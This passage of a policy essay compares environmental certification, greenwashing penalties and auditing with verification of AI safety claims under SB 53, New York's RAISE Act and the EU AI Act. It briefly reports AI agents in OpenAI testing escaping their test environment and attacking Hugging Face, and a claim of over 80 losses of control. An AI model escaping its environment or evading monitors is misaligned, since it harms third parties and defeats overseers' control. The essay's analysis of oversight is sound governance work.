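| Pooled funding and assignment | Developers pay into a fund, and a public body chooses the evaluator | Gujarat tested both, but only together with repeat measurements and higher fees |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer | Analogy with accounting |
| Accreditation | An outside body approves evaluators and can remove them | Mixed; Gujarat and the palm oil scheme both had versions of it, and audits still failed |
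| Auditor of auditors | A public-interest body inspects evaluators' work | Partial; inspections resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat |
| Licensed private verifiers | The state licenses competing evaluators, and each developer picks one | Weak; this is close to Gujarat's old system |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is the model for an auditor of auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest American audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund most of its work, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the board found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The board chooses many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably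 lower. Its inspections give investors regular information about auditors' failures, which palm oil buyers lack.

The board's history also supports cooling-off periods. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and revised some of its work before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Repeat checks work only if the auditor cannot find out where they will happen, and staff who leave the inspector to work for the auditor can take that information with them.

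In 2025 California considered SB 813, a bill under which the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. Supporters of such schemes hope that private verifiers will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. But Gujarat also had licensed auditors who competed for clients and could lose their licence for false reports. The evidence would better support the design if the state, not the developer, assigned the verifier and had someone repeat part of the verifier's work.

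A closer copy of the Gujarat system would charge developers a levy and assign each an evaluator for several years, since learning a company's systems takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for the same reason in complex fields such as financial auditing. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator misreported the results of ten tests, the second team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of those tests.

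Some parts of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to copy for AI. The state had dozens of audit firms to assign, while only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model in depth. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment does not show how companies would respond to a levy. Repeat tests can expose a wrong score. They cannot expose a wrong judgment that a model is "below the threshold", because a second team might reasonably weigh the same scores differently.

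Repeat tests could start before any law creates a fund or a supervisor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits and publish the results. A donor that already supports an evaluator could set aside part of each grant for a second team. The developer would need to give that team the same model and access.

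## Penalties for false claims

Even if a second team exposes a false safety result, the developer has little reason to be more careful next time unless the exposure costs it something. As with the shirt labels, a false claim is profitable whenever the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, which includes fines, compensation and lost sales. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. If a false claim earns $10 million and has a 5% chance of detection, only a penalty above $200 million will deter it.

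Audits and whistleblowers can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter a false claim. For example, an audit might have a 30% chance of catching the claim, and 20 employees might know the truth, each with a 2% chance of reporting it.

| How the claim could come to light | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders happen to find it | 5% | $200 million |
| Outsiders or an audit | 34% | $30 million |
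| Outsiders or employees | 37% | $27 million |
| All three | 56% | $18 million |

The table assumes that the three chances are independent, but they may not be, since a company that can hide evidence from outsiders can probably hide some of it from an auditor too. Very large penalties also have a limit, because a company worth $50 million cannot pay a $200 million penalty.

### What greenwashing has cost

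Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, also sued over the company's "clean diesel" advertisements, and Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche repaid car owners more than $9.5 billion. Together, these sums come to over $23,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars involved in the United States. Two Volkswagen employees also went to prison there.

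Penalties for misleading statements alone are usually far smaller. DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, told investors that environmental and social criteria were part of its "DNA". Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said publicly in 2021 that the company had exaggerated how widely it used them. DWS paid $19 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 and €25 million to Frankfurt prosecutors in 2025. Together, these penalties were less than 2% of its 2021 revenue.

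In April 2025 an Australian court ordered the local branch of Clorox to pay A$8.25 million over rubbish bags advertised as "50% ocean plastic". Collectors had gathered the plastic in Indonesian communities up to 50 kilometres from the sea. If such a false claim has a 5% chance of being detected, a penalty of that size deters only sellers who expect to gain less than about A$410,000. Nobody knows the real chance of detection, because false claims that go unnoticed can't be counted.

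### Facts about today and promises about 2050

American courts treat statements about what a product is differently from promises about what a company will do. *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability in the United States* (Husselbee, 2026), a review Harvard Law School published in August, explains the difference through about a dozen cases. Most of these cases are at an early stage or ended there, so they more often show which complaints can go forward than which claims are false.

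For a claim about the present, courts mainly ask whether it is specific enough to test and would mislead a reasonable consumer. They call vague boasts "puffery" and assume that nobody relies on them. In a case about two claims on a seafood product sold by Walmart, the judge dismissed the complaint about "we're on a path to becoming a regenerative company" as too vague, but let the complaint about "100% Sustainably Sourced" proceed.

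In February 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a consumer lawsuit over the same Apple Watch claim that failed in Frankfurt, and the consumers have appealed. According to Husselbee, the judge held that the consumers had to give reasons to think that Apple's own offsets had failed, and that calling carbon offsets unreliable in general was not enough. A similar case against Delta Air Lines went forward because the complaint described specific faults in the airline's offsets.

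The shoe company Allbirds won dismissal of a complaint that its carbon footprint figures left out some sources of emissions. Allbirds had disclosed what it counted, and the judge treated the complaint as criticism of its method, not evidence of a false statement. An AI developer that openly reports a weak safety test might have the same defence.

A promise about the future is harder to challenge because a company can fail to keep it without having been dishonest. In a case about Coca-Cola's recycling pledges, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. distinguished a company that tries and falls short from one that never meant to try and so misled people about its intentions. The meat company Tyson Foods faced a similar complaint over its pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and a judge let the case proceed because Tyson had done so little to meet the pledge. Tyson settled in November 2025.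 For five years, it may not make new claims about cutting emissions or repeat old ones unless an agreed expert verifies them. That remedy may do more than a modest fine because it raises the chance of catching the next false claim before consumers see it.

A law also won't deter companies that expect no one to enforce it. California requires companies that advertise carbon neutrality to publish the calculations and offsets behind the claim. The requirement took full effect in January 2025, but Husselbee found no reported enforcement action or lawsuit under it by mid-2026.

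### Companies that go silent

Penalties can also discourage true claims. Suppose an honest claim would earn a company $100,000 but carries a 2% chance of a mistaken lawsuit that costs $10 million. The expected cost is $200,000, so the company doesn't make the claim. If clearer rules cut the chance of a mistaken lawsuit to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the claim is worth making. Higher penalties therefore work best where courts can reliably tell true claims from false ones.

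Companies that stay quiet about their environmental efforts are said to be "greenhushing". South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. In its next survey, published in 2024, 58% of about 1,400 companies said they were cutting back on climate communication, and many of them blamed changing regulations.

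These surveys show that greenhushing is common among the companies that take part in them, which probably care more about the climate than most. They don't show how many of the withheld claims were true. If a company drops a claim it could not have supported, the law has worked as intended.

Lawsuits with other aims can silence companies too. In 2024 Texas and nine other states sued three large fund managers, alleging that their membership of climate alliances breached competition law. Husselbee reports that BlackRock and many others then left one of the alliances, and that the alliance stopped tracking what its members did.

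### The new laws on AI safety claims

For the most dangerous AI risks, California has made silence illegal. Its law SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies most fully to "large frontier developers". These are companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, each of them must:

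- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and its use of outside evaluators, and comply with it
- publish a report no later than each new model's release, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement
- publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days

A system card can serve as the report. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. A false claim about how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager would normally fall outside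 the ban.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. It deters only false claims worth less than $1 million if detection is certain, or less than $50,000 if the chance of detection is 5%. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a misled customer or competitor cannot use the law directly. A developer that makes several false statements could face several penalties, but the text has no rule for counting them.

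SB 53 could do more to improve detection through its protection of whistleblowers. Developers must not punish certain employees for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the new rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. If only five of the 20 employees in the earlier example were willing to consider reporting, the chance that at least one would report would fall from 33% to about 10%. Older Californian law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, so the actual drop may be smaller. SB 53 offers no reward, while the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects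 in large cases.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of this. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same ban on false statements and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules and require further disclosures. Large developers fund the office, which could eventually make safety reports easier to compare, something SB 53 does little to achieve.

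The European Union has much larger fines. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If a false claim had a 5% chance of being detected, that fine would be enough to deter one worth up to €30 million. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

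Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report before release, explaining how they assessed the risks and why they consider them acceptable. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The public gets at most a summary of the report, so customers depend on the AI Office to notice false statements in the full version.

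### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but argued that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

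In September the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check this accusation more easily than the first, because they can see whether a document has been published. Both are accusations by a campaign group, not court findings.

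In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the gap a mistake. The law requires developers to report most kinds of incident only if the incident injured or killed someone or caused catastrophic harm. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

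### Older laws against exaggerated claims

Consumer and securities laws already forbid many false claims about AI safety, even though they don't mention it. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general investigated under ordinary consumer law and concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

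Federal penalties for false claims about AI have been small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle with the FTC. None of the three cases involved a dangerous model.

Investors who sue for fraud must show that a false statement was important, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that it caused their loss. Consumers usually need to show less. Husselbee points out that what a company tells one group can become evidence in a lawsuit by the other. An AI developer that warns investors about catastrophic risks while advertising its product as safe could face the same problem.

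### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida had filed a similar lawsuit in June.

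*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. The company also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern earlier events. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Later improvements would not make an earlier claim true, but they could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change.

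If courts follow the greenwashing cases, the states' evidence will vary in strength. A general assurance that ChatGPT is "safe" might count as puffery. OpenAI's claimed age rating for the app, 12 or 13 and over, is more specific, so a court could compare it with what the app told children of that age. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, but under the reasoning in the Coca-Cola case, they would need evidence that OpenAI never intended to keep it.

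Texas sued separately later that month and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as personally liable. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A general law against deception may therefore deter false safety claims better than SB 53, which was written for AI. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of similar claims by nearly every state over social media's effects on teenagers.

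California's lawsuit, filed in November, is closer to the subject of system cards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and well monitored, and that it broke its own internal policies. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attorney general also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said that an ongoing review had found nothing close to the July attack. Both statements could be true if the other incidents were minor, but outsiders can't check that without the records.

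Those records are part of the dispute. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court. But if a company can withhold its records with little consequence, the chance of detecting a false claim stays low however large the penalty.

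### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more demanding law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

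Most of these measures would improve detection. An evaluator inside the company could check a safety report against the underlying records before the model is released, whereas a state attorney general has to request those records after something has gone wrong.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The concern has some basis, because established companies can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% at one with $20 billion. But a waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Legislators could reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small ones and preventing developers from choosing the evaluators. Anthropic's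 interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea.

### Whether the duty to be truthful rewards weak promises

A developer that makes many specific promises is more likely to fail an audit against its own policy, and under SB 53 it risks a fine. Suppose a developer makes 40 specific promises and has a 3% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It would average 1.2 breaches a year, and a competitor with five such promises would average 0.15. If the state punished every breach with the maximum fine, the more ambitious developer would pay about $1 million more a year on average. Large developers can easily afford that, but their lawyers may still advise them to write "we aim to" instead of "we will". Higher fines would deter more lies, but they would also give developers more reason to follow that advice.

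There are early signs of such caution. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. That separation may make it harder to use SB 53 to punish breaches of the voluntary policy. In February 2026 the company also loosened that policy's commitment to hold back training when safeguards were inadequate. It cited competition and the lack of national rules, not the risk of penalties, so the change is weak evidence of the law's effect.

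Legislators can limit the problem by setting minimum promises. SB 53 requires a framework to cover capability thresholds, but the developer decides where to set them. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and the EU's code goes further by requiring outside evaluation in most cases. A developer that must have an outsider test every major model cannot escape that duty by leaving it out of its policy. It could still promise more than the minimum, and the good-faith exception in the two American laws gives it some protection if it makes an honest mistake in describing how well it kept the promise.

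## How far the environmental precedent applies to AI

Defined terms, outside checks and fines have all improved some environmental claims, but they will help with AI only if safety claims resemble environmental ones in relevant ways. The strongest similarity is that buyers cannot see for themselves whether either kind of claim is true. The two cases differ most in how the worst harm happens.

### Why Wi-Fi is a poor model

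Much of the early work on AI standards took place in engineering bodies such as the IEEE, which is best known for Wi-Fi. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, argue that AI certification should build on sustainability schemes instead. Manufacturers follow networking standards without inspection because a laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard can't connect to the router, and its owner will return it. But a model trained on data that people never agreed to share works just as well as one trained on properly collected data. In a 2021 version of the paper, Matus and Veale wrote that networking standards are "likely to fail" at governing such hidden qualities.

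They see traded commodities as a closer match. Buyers cannot see how a commodity was produced, and many firms handle it along the way. In both commodities and machine learning, companies at the centre tend to gain more than workers at the edges. In January 2023, for example, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

The point about enforcement is convincing and applies to almost every claim in a system card. The point about supply chains applies to fewer claims, such as those about training data, working conditions and products built on another company's model. For a claim about whether a model helps people make weapons, one developer trained the model, tested it and holds most of the evidence, so an auditor has far less to trace than an auditor of palm oil does.

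### Whether certification reduced harm

A scheme can certify only producers that meet its standard and still change nothing, because joining is cheapest for producers that already meet it. Suppose certified forests lose 0.5% of their trees a year and other forests lose 1.5%. If the certified forests were already losing only 0.5% before they joined, the label correctly identifies the better forests, but certification has not reduced their losses. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the certificate.

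*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare plantations certified under the RSPO, the palm oil scheme, with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Certified plantations lost forest at 6.6% a year, against an estimated 9.8% without certification, a reduction of a third. The paper found no effect on fires or on the clearing of forest on peat, which stores large amounts of carbon.

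Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification had saved only about 21 square kilometres of forest by 2015. Indonesian oil palm plantations as a whole lost about 23,900 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015. Most certified plantations were old and had cleared nearly all their forest before they joined. Carlson and colleagues suggest that some growers may even have had a reason to clear land before stricter rules on new planting arrived in 2010.

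*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) compared 64 Mexican forests certified under the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a leading timber scheme, with similar uncertified forests. It found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation, and neither did the journal version (Blackman and colleagues, 2018). One likely reason is that the scheme's early promoters in Mexico had concentrated on forests that were already well managed.

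However, the Mexican study could easily have missed a real effect. In one comparison of forests where loggers select individual trees, the average forest lost only 0.16% of its area a year. The margin of error was so wide that certification could have cut that loss by 60% undetected. The researchers also could not measure damage short of clearing, such as the loss of the largest trees.

Other studies are more favourable. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that FSC certification in Indonesian Borneo reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and air pollution by 31%, but increased the number or size of gaps inside the forest. According to Blackman and colleagues, of six earlier studies that corrected for self-selection, only this one found less deforestation.

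Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, placed cameras in seven pairs of logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions, and forest elephants 2.5 times as often. A plausible reason is that certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out patrols against illegal hunters. But the researchers had no photographs from before certification, so some of the difference may have already existed.

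Keeping a promise does not necessarily reduce harm either. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) compared plantations supplying mills whose owners had pledged to end deforestation with plantations supplying mills without a pledge. Annual forest loss fell from 7.10% in 2001–2012 to 0.48% in 2018–2020 in the first group, and from 7.12% to 0.62% in the second. Companies mostly kept their pledges, but the researchers found no sign that the pledges had made a difference. Little forest was left to clear, palm oil prices were low and the government had restricted new plantations. The pledges may also have discouraged clearing by growers they didn't cover, which would hide part of their effect.

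A developer that promises to hold back any model above a capability threshold may likewise keep its promise only because none of its models has reached the threshold, so its record would not show what it would do with one that had. A voluntary AI certificate would probably also attract the most careful developers first, so a low accident rate among certificate holders would be weak evidence that the certificate prevented any accidents. To reduce risk, the scheme would have to require precautions that developers would not otherwise take, and include the developers whose models are most dangerous.

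### Safety has no unit

AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. Brundage and colleagues report that even the criteria for passing a test often go unstated.

Like "safe", "sustainable" has no agreed unit of measurement, and accurate measurement did not keep carbon credits from failing. The organic rules avoided the problem by replacing a broad idea with narrow conditions. An AI certificate could similarly state that a filter for biological questions covers every customer, or that a named version of a model withstood a particular attack for 40 hours.

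The lack of a unit for measuring safety is therefore a good argument against a general "safe AI" seal, but a weaker one against certifying specific claims. Such certification still allows hidden trade-offs, so someone would have to decide which claims developers must submit for checking.

### Products that change within weeks

Expiring certificates and repeat reviews work only if the auditor knows the product has changed. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model while outsiders are still testing it, and that overloaded providers may switch to a weaker version without telling anyone.

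Environmental schemes also have to track things that keep changing. Stigler and colleagues calculated that a trading link between a palm oil refinery and a mill had only a 47% chance of lasting into the next year. Satellites help because they can observe a plantation without the grower's cooperation. But Carlson and colleagues could not use them to check whether growers had protected the areas they were supposed to, because the scheme did not require growers to publish the boundaries of those areas.

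Outsiders can monitor a public AI model in a similar way. Software can send it the same questions every day and flag a change in the pattern of its answers. An auditor can use these flags to decide when to look again, though they don't show whether the model has become more dangerous. As with the plantations, the method depends on disclosure, and here the developer must first publish which version the auditor examined. The method does not work for internal models.

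### Failures too rare to sample

Environmental labels mostly deal with harm that adds up gradually. If 5% of labelled refrigerators use too much electricity, the programme loses a small part of its benefit. With AI, a single failure could do more damage than all the other failures combined, and an ordinary test sample is unlikely to include it.

If a tester runs *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean trials show only that the model fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. If customers use it 100 million times a day, it could still fail 30,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the tester would need 30 million clean trials that are representative of real use. The estimate is even less useful when an attacker is searching for a request that makes the model fail.

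Inspection can also fail badly when the harm is a rare disaster. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam at Brumadinho stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people.

The best reply is that other industries manage such risks without relying on sampling. Aircraft and nuclear engineers list the ways a system could fail, add several independent safeguards, investigate near misses and write out the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Auditors can check each part of that argument. For example, they might confirm that a dangerous request must pass three filters, then test whether the same trick defeats all three. If each filter misses one dangerous request in 100, one in a million gets through when the misses are independent, but one in 100 gets through when the same trick defeats all three. Eco-labels offer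 little guidance on this kind of analysis, which is the most serious limit to the comparison.

### People who never chose the product

A label cannot protect the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, who may never have used the model. Much environmental harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product, so eco-labels depend on buyers who care about strangers. The person who buys soap made with palm oil, for example, is rarely the one who breathes smoke from the burning forest.

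The evidence that shoppers respond to eco-labels is mixed. *Effects of environmental impact labels on the sustainability of food purchases* found that labels cut the greenhouse gas emissions of purchases by about 14% in an experimental online supermarket. *Testing the effect of ecolabels on the environmental impact of food purchases* reports no significant effect in a trial in real workplace cafeterias. It estimated that labels reduced the environmental impact of the meals sold by 1.4%, but because only 19 cafeterias used labels, anything from a 34% reduction to a 31% increase was plausible.

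Large buyers have more power than individual shoppers. By 2017, Carlson and colleagues note, almost 400 companies that dealt in palm oil, soy, timber or cattle had made public commitments on sustainable sourcing, and more than half of these commitments referred to certification. Hospitals, banks and insurers could likewise refuse to deal with any AI developer that had not passed an audit, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules. Developers would then have much the same reason to get certified as the laptop maker, because they could not sell to these buyers without a certificate.

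The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil certified only about a fifth of the world's palm oil, and other growers still found buyers. An AI scheme that covered a fifth of the leading developers would leave bystanders exposed to harm from the rest. Voluntary certification may be enough where the buyer bears most of the harm, for instance when a customer-service agent gives wrong refunds. The law probably has to require certification where the harm could fall on anyone.

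### A handful of developers

Carlson and colleagues' data covered 2,331 plantations, far more than any inspector could watch closely. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could keep staff permanently at each one, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. The disadvantage is that auditors would depend on very few clients, though they would depend on them less if a public body assigned and paid the auditors.

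Having so few AI developers also makes it hard to learn whether the checks work. The Gujarat experiment compared hundreds of factories, while Zwerts and colleagues describe their 14 logging concessions as a low number from a statistical perspective. With five AI developers, a single accident could reverse the result of a comparison. Regulators could instead randomise product updates, which are more numerous. They might give a randomly chosen half an extra outside review, then count the serious faults found in each half over the following three months. This would show whether reviews catch common faults, but not whether they prevent catastrophes.

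### Financial audits, aircraft and milk

Brundage and colleagues draw most of their lessons from fields other than environmental certification. Financial auditing comes closest to what an AI audit would require, because accountants routinely examine a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Certifiers of consumer products rarely get such broad access. Accountants also distinguish mistakes from fraud, and have professional duties to the public as well as to the client. But financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, and auditors' independence has often been doubtful. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

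Aviation has two safeguards for dangerous products that eco-labels most obviously lack. Regulators approve a design before it carries passengers, and airlines must report serious incidents even when nobody dies. The system weakened when the American regulator left too much of the approval work to the manufacturer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

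Food inspectors test at several stages, so a test at the factory can catch contaminated milk that a test at the farm missed. After inspectors failed to stop a Chinese company from selling baby formula containing the chemical melamine in 2008, many parents avoided Chinese milk products of every brand for at least a decade. Careful AI developers have a commercial reason to want checks on careless ones, because one company's failure could similarly spread distrust to the others.

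European product safety law offers a compromise between self-certification and outside approval. Manufacturers may certify most products themselves, but they must test them against common standards, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must review the design. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could self-certify a restaurant booking assistant but would need outside approval for a model that might help someone make weapons.

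Penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems, suits AI safeguards better than a checklist does because testers can combine several small weaknesses into one serious attack. As with other tests of safeguards, though, a failed attack proves little if a real attacker would try harder.

Failures in these fields tend to become visible, an advantage that environmental regulators often lack. Investigators can examine a crashed plane, and a bankrupt company's creditors will ask where the money went. By contrast, nobody may ever learn that a certified plantation cleared a protected forest before the auditor arrived, or that a model gave useful advice to a secret weapons programme. Airlines also lose customers after a crash, so their interests largely match the public's, whereas polluters and AI developers can profit while others bear the damage.

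Eco-labels also show what can happen when private certifiers compete for clients without a strong supervisor. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on conversations with experts in fields including sustainability, aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. The unit warns of a "race to the bottom", in which unfounded certificates also damage trust in sound ones. It recommends that schemes learn from their results and remove poor certifiers, but removal is hard when few others can take over the work, as in palm oil.

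Environmental certification is therefore most useful for deciding what developers should be allowed to claim and who should check those claims, while aviation is the better guide to whether they should release a dangerous model. The table rates each environmental mechanism by how well it worked and how closely the AI case resembles it.

| Mechanism | What it fixed for environmental claims | AI counterpart | Evidence for transfer |
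|---|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Gave "organic" conditions that an inspector can check | Test results and conditions printed beside each claim | Moderate for specific claims, weak for "safe" |
| Shared measurement rules | Made products in one category comparable | Common prompts, graders and numbers of attempts | Moderate for everyday harms, weak for catastrophic ones |
| Tests in ordinary use | Exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions | Tests through customer accounts; audited samples of company logs | Strong for public products, weak for internal models |
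| Published figures | Let buyers see more than a pass mark | A dated list of planned tests, with every result | Moderate; the best evidence comes from drug trials |
| Outside certification and retesting | Ended Energy Star labels on the maker's word alone | Independent tests before release and after major updates | Moderate; nobody has repeated the covert test |
| Assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks | Cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about 80% | A levy on developers, with a second team repeating some tests | Moderate; strong experiment, but AI has few evaluators |
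| Penalties | Made some false claims expensive | Fines, lawsuits and protection for whistleblowers | Moderate where outsiders can get the records, otherwise weak |
| Certification as a way to reduce harm | Slowed forest loss on certified Indonesian plantations; no detectable effect in Mexico | Compulsory precautions for the most dangerous models | Weak |
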